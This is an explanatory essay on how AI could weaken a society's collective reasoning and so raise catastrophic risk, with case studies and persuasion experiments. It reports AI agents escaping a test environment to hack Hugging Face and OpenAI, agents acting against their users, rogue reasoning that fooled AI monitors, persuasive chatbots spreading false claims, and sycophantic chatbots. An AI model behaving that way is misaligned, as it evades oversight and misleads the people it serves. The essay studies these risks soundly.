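# AI, collective reasoning and long-run catastrophic risk: how a society that reasons worse could be in more danger, and whether anyone can steer it

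## What is societal epistemics, and what would it mean for it to get worse?

Societal epistemics means how well a society finds out what is true, reasons about it, and uses the result to make decisions. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Scientists, courts, newspapers, statistics offices, schools, search engines and family group chats each do some of this work, and nobody is in charge of it. They are all part of the information ecosystem, which is the people, institutions, platforms and AI systems that produce, filter, check and spread information.

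AI systems have recently become part of that ecosystem. People ask chatbots questions they used to put to a search engine or a doctor, journalists and civil servants draft with the same tools, and other AI systems choose which posts people see. Some researchers fear that these changes could leave societies worse at noticing dangers, agreeing on them and acting in time, which would raise the chance of a global catastrophe, including one caused by AI. AI may also improve collective reasoning. Whether the fear is sound depends first on what "worse" means, and the obvious measures, such as how many people believe false things or trust the government, can mislead.

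### What a society has to do

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, defines "epistemic security" as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. The report ties the idea to collective action, since a democracy cannot coordinate its response to a pandemic or to climate change without information that people can rely on.

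Their definition covers the handling of information, which involves gathering evidence, checking it and spreading it. A society in danger must also reach enough agreement to act, and correct its mistakes. In an outbreak of a new disease, hospitals notice odd cases, laboratories test samples, health officials tell the public, the government and most citizens settle on a response, and everyone revises the advice if the first guess about how the disease spreads proves wrong. The agreement need not be unanimous, and how much is enough depends on the action. A vaccination campaign can succeed even if a stubborn minority opposes it, but a treaty that needs two thirds of a senate fails if slightly more than a third refuse.

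Being good at one task does not make a society good at the next. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that in some respects the world has never done better: science has produced vaccines against diseases that once devastated whole societies, and good information can travel further and faster than ever. But people also have to respond to the information they receive, and producing better information does not guarantee that they will.

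Delay in getting facts to the public can also be enough to do damage, whatever officials themselves know. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes how officials in Britain were slow to report the facts of an isolated act of violence before the Southport riots of 2024. In the meantime, invented stories about the perpetrator's identity spread and fed hostility towards Muslims and migrants.

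Collective reasoning can also fail inside institutions. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists threats to what citizens believe, such as the homogenization of belief, and threats to the institutions that deal with citizens, such as an "epistemic flood" and decisions that nobody can audit. One concern is that AI could make institutions process and respond to public input less faithfully. A ministry that can no longer tell real letters from machine-made ones has this problem even if every citizen is well informed.

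### Accuracy, agreement, trust and good decisions

In public discussion, people often conflate four things that can change independently: whether people's beliefs are accurate, whether they agree with each other, whether they trust their institutions, and whether they make good decisions.

Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. For much of the twentieth century doctors broadly agreed that stress and stomach acid caused most stomach ulcers, and patients trusted them. A survey of polarisation or of confidence in medicine in 1975 would not have revealed that the doctors were wrong. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most ulcers to a bacterium, and standard treatment took about a decade to change. This was the fifth task, correction, which begins with somebody who disagrees. A society needs enough agreement to act, but with too much it may stop looking for its errors.

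Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable a source is, and people can trust a source too little or too much. Customers of Metro Bank, a British lender, trusted it too little in 2019. Seger recounts that they withdrew money after false rumours about the bank's stability spread on WhatsApp, although the bank was solvent. A real fall in its share price made the rumours more credible. Now suppose that a food-safety agency begins to hide bad test results, and half the public stops believing it. Pollsters would record a collapse of trust, but the doubters would be judging the agency more accurately than the people who still believed it. The damage would have begun when the agency started hiding results, and a campaign to restore confidence would make it worse.

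Seger cites a finding that only 43% of Britons believe the government is trustworthy. She reasonably treats this as a weakness in a crisis, because people who distrust officials may ignore a sound instruction to stay put. But the figure alone cannot show whether Britons trust their government too little, since that depends on how much trust the government has earned.

A group can make bad decisions even when its members' beliefs are accurate. A depositor who knows that a rumour about his bank is false still has a reason to join the queue if he expects his neighbours to believe it, because a run can sink a sound bank and the last in line may have to wait for their money. Everyone in the queue might hold accurate beliefs about the bank's balance sheet but lack confidence that the others will leave their money in, and fact-checking alone would not give them that confidence.

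The distinction affects how to read evidence about AI. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's opinions measures influence. It is evidence about accuracy only if the researchers also check whether the opinions moved towards the truth, and about decisions only if they track what people did afterwards.

### Catastrophic risk and risk factors

Catastrophic risk, in the broad sense, is the chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Writers divide this range differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call harm catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible. Their threshold counts people affected, not only people killed, and their historical examples include the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They reserve "existential"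 for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the second idea central in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case. Bales (2025) notes that Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people still use the term in different ways. Arguments about probability often go wrong as a result, because an estimate for extinction does not apply to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

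Bad collective reasoning kills nobody directly. Its natural place in this scheme is as a risk factor, a condition that causes no catastrophe by itself but makes catastrophes from other causes more likely. (The opposite, a condition that makes them less likely, is a security factor.) Ord borrowed the approach from public health. Epidemiologists sort deaths by disease, into cancer, heart attacks and so on, and then ask a question that cuts across the list: how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked? Ord asks the same of great-power war, and his measure is a subtraction:

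*contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe, with the factor as it is now) − P(catastrophe, with the factor in its best state)*

To use invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe this century is 10%, but would be 7% in a society that reasoned as well as a society can, then poor collective reasoning contributes three percentage points. Those points are already included in the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI, just as deaths from smoking are already included in deaths from cancer. Contributions from different factors can also overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The added risk from a decline in collective reasoning is the risk in a society that reasons worse than today's, minus the present risk.

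For societal epistemics, the measure is easier to understand than to calculate. It is easy to picture the absence of smoking or of great-power war, but the best state of collective reasoning has no obvious zero point and no agreed scale. Ord also allows for factors that raise risk over one part of their range and lower it over another, and the ulcer case suggests that agreement is one of these. Even knowledge can raise risk as well as lower it, since the research that yields a vaccine may also show someone how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The claim that worse societal epistemics is a risk factor therefore needs support for each task.

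*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, raises a more basic objection, that there is little real difference between the two. If a factor Y makes a catastrophe X more likely, so that P(X given Y) is greater than P(X), then P(Y given X) is also greater than P(Y). The algebra is right, but both inequalities mean only that X and Y occur together more often than chance would produce, and Ord's question is about intervention. Yellowed fingers and lung cancer each make the other statistically more likely, but cleaning the fingers doesn't prevent the cancer. The subtraction has to compare the world as it is with a world in which somebody has changed the factor and left other causes alone. That difference is much harder to observe than a correlation, because countries that reason badly may also be poor or at war.

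The essay's other point, that one thing can be both a risk and a risk factor, is stronger. Climate change, for example, might ruin civilisation directly and also make it more vulnerable to other threats.

### From information warfare to epistemic risk

Herbert Lin (2019), a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a corrupted information ecosystem multiplies the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change. He also argued that digital information warfare had become an existential threat in its own right, because it could bring about a global "information dystopia" without the shared logic and truth that democratic self-government depends on.

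The Bulletin's 2020 Clock statement, reproduced by MAHB, a network based at Stanford, made only the more modest claim. It named two existential dangers, nuclear war and climate change, and treated information warfare as a "threat multiplier" that undercuts society's ability to respond. That claim is also easier to defend. For the stronger claim to hold in Ord's sense, the dystopia would have to be permanent. A society that can no longer correct its errors might remain a dystopia permanently, but that needs a separate argument.

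Lin describes a threat from attackers. The 2020 report on epistemic security, *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies*, also covers "blunderers", who do harm without meaning to, and weaknesses that are no one's fault. It names an abundance of information that spreads attention thin, insular communities that reject whatever challenges them, and technologies that make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. Because these problems interact, it warns against trying to solve each one separately with a narrow fix.

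They reached these conclusions by working through invented but plausible crises in workshops. The think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security used a similar method in September 2025, when they brought together 30 experts to map four scenarios, including a bank panic driven by deepfakes. Such exercises are good at finding ways a system could break, but they don't show how often it does. Seger says that earlier ones anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and dynamics like those of Southport, but that is an organiser's own assessment, and a few correct predictions mean little without knowing how many were wrong.

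A society's reasoning can get worse relative to what the society needs, even if it does not decline. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), argued that epistemic security deserves priority even if its present state is not especially dire and the threats to it do not grow much. Her reason is that the threshold is rising, meaning that societies need more epistemic security to prepare for the risks they face or respond to them. For example, a society that takes two years to settle a scientific dispute may cope with a slow danger but fail against one that leaves it two months.

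If Seger is right, studies which find that people are no more misinformed than their parents were cannot settle the question, because they don't measure how well a society needs to reason. But her argument needs evidence that this threshold is rising, which evidence about misinformation cannot supply.

AI moved from the edge of this discussion to its centre as people began to think with it as well as read what it produced. Grey and Segerie class "epistemic erosion" among the systemic risks of AI, which arise from the way many systems and institutions fit together and do not require any single AI system to behave badly. The fullest statement so far appeared in June 2026, with 30 authors, Seger and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among them. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, use the term for dangers to the ability of people together to get their beliefs right,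 to reason soundly and to keep the information around them in good order. They single out three mechanisms:

- **Persuasion and manipulation.** People can use AI to manipulate others for money or political gain, to radicalise them or to escalate a conflict. Harm can also come without intent, for example through sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
- **Cognitive offloading.** This means handing a mental task, such as remembering, judging or arguing, to a tool. People have always done it, but Yang and colleagues hold that AI allows it in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies, at the risk of cognitive decline.
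- **Feedback loops.** People learn from AI output, AI systems learn from what people and other AI systems write, and the range of ideas on which all of them draw can narrow.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the same worries under other names: distortion and manipulation, collective cognitive atrophy, and homogenization. Its simple example of the loop is an AI system reporting some news, which other AI systems then take in and spread further. The overlap shows that researchers are converging on what to watch, but it isn't evidence of how large any of the effects are.

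Yang and colleagues make some claims more firmly than others. They say that feedback loops already drive homogenization, but only that these loops may lead to fragmentation, in which groups no longer share a common picture of the world. They say that the three mechanisms "likely" amplify one another, that humanity's ability to handle other dangers "may" depend on how resilient its institutions are, and that AI could be an unprecedented means of improvement, though not by default. They argue from risk: the harm would be grave, there is some evidence for the mechanisms, and waiting might erode the capacity a society would need to respond. Such an argument can justify precautions without a forecast that decline will happen. But it still depends on a link between poorer reasoning and catastrophe, which evidence that a chatbot can change minds or weaken skills does not by itself establish.

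## How could worse collective reasoning lead to a catastrophe?

Warnings of an AI catastrophe rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could cause one, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin adds that the literature tends to neglect second-order effects, as when automation causes mass unemployment, which then destabilises politics. Most harm from worse collective reasoning would be indirect in this way, because it would come from a society mishandling some other danger.

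### Five links in a chain

A society usually has to do five things to survive a new danger. Someone has to notice the danger, and enough people have to agree that it is real. Then those with authority have to decide what to do, others have to carry out the decision, and someone has to correct any part of the response that turns out to be wrong.

Each link can fail while the others are sound. People may stop looking for dangers. Grey and Segerie describe one way AI could cause this, "epistemic learned helplessness", in which checking what is true becomes so hard that people give up trying. Agreement fails when the evidence comes from a source half the public distrusts, or when an industry funds efforts to cast doubt on it. A government may accept that a danger is real and still put off a decision because the drawbacks would come before the next election and the benefits after it. It may pass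 a law that nobody enforces. A minister who has staked a career on a policy may ignore signs that it isn't working.

Small losses add up along the chain. If each of the five links held 98% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). If each held 95.6% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 80% of the time. So a loss of two or three percentage points at every link would double the share of dangers that the society mishandles, from about 10% to 20%. Few studies of a single link could detect a loss that small.

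In practice, a society has more room for error than this, because it can go back and repair an earlier link. A government that dismissed a warning in spring, for example, may accept it in autumn. Such corrections help a lot when there is time for a second try, but hardly at all in a disaster that allows none.

A society that gets worse at noticing dangers may also get worse at deciding what to do about them. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe experiments in which small groups took on a wide range of tasks, from brainstorming to moral reasoning. A single factor explained 43% of the variance in how well the groups did, much as general intelligence does for individuals. This result may not extend to whole countries, but if it does, the two abilities will tend to decline together.

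### The chain in three cases

Protecting the ozone layer is the standard example of success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. Yang and Sandberg describe the scientists around Molina, Rowland and Paul Crutzen as a "committed minority", a small group whose persistent research and outreach eventually persuaded scientific societies and then international organisations.

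Even so, the warning was nearly late. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole, and tightened it several times as the evidence came in. Monitoring since then has worked too. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

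However, conditions were favorable. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and anyone with the right instrument can measure the gases in the air. The case shows that the chain can hold for a global danger, but it is weak evidence of how often the chain would hold for one that is harder to measure or more profitable to ignore.

The American government decided and acted quickly on a false belief when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Its intelligence agencies had concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case on biological weapons rested on one informant, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had been unable to question. State Department analysts dissented on the nuclear claim. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November and found no stockpiles, but the invasion went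 ahead in March. In 2004 the American-led search team concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles.

The correction came only after the decision to go to war. An earlier correction might have changed that decision, but leaders had other reasons for the war, and historians still argue over how much the intelligence mattered. Agreement among several agencies also provides little more evidence than one agency's judgement when they all rely on the same informant. Yang and Sandberg note that groups tend to do worse when their members' judgements are highly correlated.

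In the third case, in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that a team inside OpenAI had noticed by late May that models were reaching the open internet. The company later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its staff had seen part of what was happening but had not understood what it meant.

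Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, through monitoring that uses AI to sort through security data, and published an account on 16 July, within days of finding it. It did not yet know whose model was responsible, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Commercial AI models had been little help in the investigation because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company ran an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on its own machines. It also informed the police and brought in outside specialists, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026).

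Later that month OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, then called for independent experts to lead or review investigations of such incidents. In May, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

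OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on terms it set. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried it out and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. According to The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the investigators could study the logs only in the company's offices, where they spent six days, and could examine only one week of a two-month episode. They learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day of their visit. Because there were more than 1,000 very long transcripts, they used AI models to read them, and those models often took the rogue agents' reasoning at face value. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems,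 which the investigation did not cover, was probably the more important part.

So correction partly worked. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the break-in quickly, and OpenAI, which later paused some of its training, published its own report on the full two months. But correction depended on the company under investigation giving its consent and on the victim having good monitoring. Reporting such incidents is still voluntary in the United States. For that reason, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress quoted in the Indian Express, could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, though he believed it was.

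### From a broken link to a catastrophe

None of these cases was a global catastrophe. Looking at the situations where a failure of collective reasoning would do the most damage helps show how it might lead to one.

People can stop acting on warnings even if nobody believes anything false. Suppose a health agency looks into 1,000 odd clusters of illness, of which 50 are the start of something serious. Its warning system flags 45 of those, along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about one alarm in three is real. Now suppose hoaxes and machine-made reports raise the number of false alarms to 285. The system still catches the same 45, but only about one alarm in seven is real, and an overworked official who no longer investigates every alarm is behaving sensibly. If the next alarm ignored is a pandemic, the agency could lose weeks in which the disease might still have been containable. People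 might also stop listening to the agency. Grey and Segerie worry that AI systems, which are always available and seem expert, will displace the human authorities whose warnings people used to hear.

Treaties fail when the parties can't check or believe each other's claims. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, some American scientists found this plausible, and the truth did not come out until the 1990s. Iraq, by contrast, was telling the truth when it said it no longer had its weapons, but officials in Washington gave its denials little credence because it had deceived inspectors before and kept poor records of what it had destroyed.

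A government that cannot tell whether other countries are complying with an arms agreement has a reason to keep a secret weapons programme in reserve, and rivals who discover it will take it as proof of bad faith. Convincing forgeries would make this worse, because a country that cheated could dismiss a genuine photograph as fake, and an innocent country could not use one to clear its name. An agreement to limit AI would also be hard to verify, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is running.

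In a military crisis, the whole chain may have to run in minutes. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase, though analysts disagree about how dangerous the moment was. A forged video of an attack, or an AI-written summary that left out a caveat, could cause the same kind of error, and a nuclear exchange would leave no time for the fifth link.

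A small group can also take power by controlling what others believe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that those people can refuse orders. Whether they refuse depends partly on what they expect everyone else to do. When hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, they took over state television, but the evening news still showed Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Crowds gathered, key units held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. A group whose AI systems filtered the news, watched for organisers and operated weapons would need fewer people to obey it, and could keep the rest from finding out how many others objected. If it took power, it might be very hard to remove.

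### Thirty years of small risks

A simple model gives a feel for how much it would matter if a society mishandled more of its dangers. Let *p* be the probability that a serious danger arises in a given year, and *m* the share of such dangers that society mishandles, with catastrophe as the result. Over *n* years:

*risk = 1 − (1 − p × m)ⁿ*

With *p* at 2% and *m* at 10%, the risk is 0.2% a year and about 5.8% over thirty years. If *m* rises to 20%, the thirty-year risk is about 11.3%. By Ord's subtraction, the extra mishandling contributes 5.5 percentage points. Doubling the frequency of dangers would have the same effect as doubling the share mishandled, because the risk depends only on their product. AI might do both. With *p* at 4% and *m* at 20%, the thirty-year risk is about 21%.

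Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The model assumes that both stay constant for thirty years, that no more than one serious danger arises in a year, and that every mishandled danger ends in catastrophe. Above all, it assumes that the years are independent, so how a society handles one danger doesn't affect the next.

Without that last assumption, the risk could be higher or lower. Suppose mishandling is a fixed trait, with a 10% chance that a society would mishandle every danger and a 90% chance that it would mishandle none. The average chance of mishandling a danger is still 10%, but the thirty-year risk falls to about 4.5%, because a society that always fails can only be destroyed once. If instead the strain of each year adds one percentage point to *m*, starting from 10%, the risk rises to nearly 14%. If a society learned from its near misses, its risk would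 be below the original 5.8%.

### Losing influence by degrees

A steadily rising *m* is close to what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, each survivable, could erode society's resilience until a modest shock causes permanent collapse. Most discussion of AI and extinction instead assumes a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, and Ord builds this assumption into his definition. Kasirzadeh's argument draws on systems analysis, in which a disturbance starts in one part of a system, spreads to connected parts, grows as other parts react, and past some threshold tips the whole system into a different state.

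Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The story is a thought experiment with no probability attached, so it can show how these developments might fit together but not how likely that is.

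Kulveit and colleagues describe a path to catastrophe that needs no final shock. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems have always needed people in order to work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending is about 70%, so companies mostly have to make what people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology could last only if enough of its followers survived to pass it on.

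If AI systems could do the work instead, this dependence would weaken. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. As more tax revenue came from AI profits and less from wages, governments would come to resemble those of oil states, which can neglect their citizens because their money comes from elsewhere. Voters might ask the state to share out the profits, but they would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen without any human or AI planning it.

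This loss of influence would also be hard to notice. The economy might be growing, crime falling and elections happening on schedule even as people's votes and spending counted for less and less. By the time the loss was obvious, people might no longer have the means to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues believe the loss could be permanent and could even lead to extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

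In August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objected that both accounts describe feedback loops in some detail, but only ones that make matters worse, and leave out the social mechanisms that might counteract them. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, as the Luddites did in England in 1811 by breaking machines and as Hollywood writers did over AI in 2023. Europe, China and the United States also have different institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a rupture that people cause because they expect transformative AI. It could come well before that AI arrives, and could redirect or stop its development.

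This is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do give reasons to doubt that states, markets and culture would keep one another in check, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But they say little about strikes, political movements or revolts, and it is hard to believe that people would lose their jobs and influence without resisting.

It is less clear whether the fight would help. The Luddites lost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. A movement that misunderstands the danger could also ban the wrong thing or start a dangerous conflict. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed uprising could entrench the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. The critique gives good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But the resistance it describes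 depends on people noticing the problem and agreeing on it in time, which worse collective reasoning would make harder.

### Whose reasoning matters?

A sceptic might say that most people's beliefs hardly affect the risk of catastrophe, because a few officials decide whether to go to war and a few hundred people at AI companies decide what to build and release. On this view, public confusion is regrettable, but the way to prevent a catastrophe is to make sure those decision-makers are well informed.

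During a missile alert, what the public believes makes almost no difference. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and public beliefs in either country did not affect what happened that night.

But the powerful usually rely on people they have never met. University chemists and Antarctic researchers discovered the threat to the ozone layer. Hugging Face raised the alarm about OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI's own staff had seen the early signs. Officials also need other people's cooperation, for example to ratify a treaty or get a population through an epidemic. When the powerful are themselves the danger, as in a coup, only other people can stop them.

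Small groups are exposed to the same problems as the wider public. Their members read much of the same news and use the same tools. Even METR's investigators, who are experts on AI, had to deal with AI assistants that were too easily persuaded. A small circle of like-minded people can also share an error that a wider group would have caught. Yang and Sandberg report a consensus among researchers that a group's performance depends more on how its members interact than on their individual skill.

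Not everybody has to reason well. Yang and Sandberg cite experiments in which a committed minority of around 25% was enough to change a group's conventions, though such a minority could just as easily be wrong. A society needs warnings to get from the people who notice a danger to the people who can act on it, and it needs enough others who can tell a sound warning from a false one. A study of AI's effect on the average user may therefore miss the most important effect, which is on the scientists, analysts, journalists and officials who pass on those warnings.

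## How strongly can AI change what people believe?

Persuasion is easier to measure than most of AI's possible effects on collective reasoning. Researchers ask people for an opinion, let a chatbot argue with them, and then ask again. Two projects alone have done this with more than 80,000 people. Both found that a few minutes of conversation shift opinions noticeably, at least for a while. It is much less clear what happens outside these studies, where people aren't paid to listen.

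### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and had most of them talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Typically they ended up 9.4 points more favourable than a control group that had no such conversation. (This doesn't mean that 9.4% of them changed sides. Many moved a little within the same camp.)

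The team then looked at what made some models more persuasive than others. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, in which developers shape how a model answers after it has learned from a mass of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

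The researchers also tried post-training models to persuade. In the method that worked, a second model predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would shift the person most, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points for models with published parameters. One of these, small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points.

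The instructions given to the model also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation, long a leading fear about AI propaganda, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point, even when the model was given the person's age, politics and reasons for their view.

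So an AI system can persuade people effectively without detailed information about each voter and without using the largest model. A group with modest resources could build such a system from an open-weight model, and no company could then switch it off.

Many people hold opinions on policy loosely, but their preferences between presidential candidates are usually firmer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with AI could change voters' preferences between candidates during the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates. They report larger shifts in preference than video advertisements usually produce, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

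### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at changing minds, which is a harder test than comparing it with advertisements. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

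| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
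| AI | An instruction to use facts and evidence | About 12.9 |

During the coaching, debaters could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Without those limits, it produced 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. It may also be smaller against a friend or family doctor, since everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger.

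In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. The sums were small, but the money was real, which makes it harder to argue that people were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

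### Why facts persuade, including false ones

At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than two a minute, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The claims may not have caused those differences, because this is a correlation between group averages and slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages. But the 2025 experiments, which tested many more models and instructions, found the same pattern.

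Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations. Each claim may shift the listener a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to that listener. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. This is often sensible, because someone who can give twenty reasons for a policy has usually studied it, but it is less reliable now that AI can produce twenty reasons for any position in seconds.

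None of these explanations requires the claims to be true, and participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. Whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model in 2025 to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use good evidence. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since a model told to produce more may run out of well-supported ones and continue without them. Instructions to supply facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in a March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

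The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener facing the most persuasive AI therefore heard about three times as many true claims as average, and about seven times as many false ones. Whether that listener ends up better informed depends on which claims they remember, and the experiments did not test this.

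A developer who trains a model only to change minds will therefore get falsehoods without asking for them, because listeners don't punish false claims. Penalising false claims in training could correct this, and although accuracy varied widely among the AI models in the 2026 study, some were more accurate than the human persuaders. But instructions to be truthful may not be enough. In all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, models backing the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those backing the opposing candidate, according to Nature Asia (2025). Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia quotes, see a risk that AI persuasion will spread errors unevenly even when the models have explicit instructions to be truthful.

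### Sycophancy, or persuasion that nobody intends

In all these experiments somebody chose a position for the AI to defend, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes its position from the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

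*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was readier to challenge them. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a company that follows its customers' preferences has a reason to keep its chatbot sycophantic.

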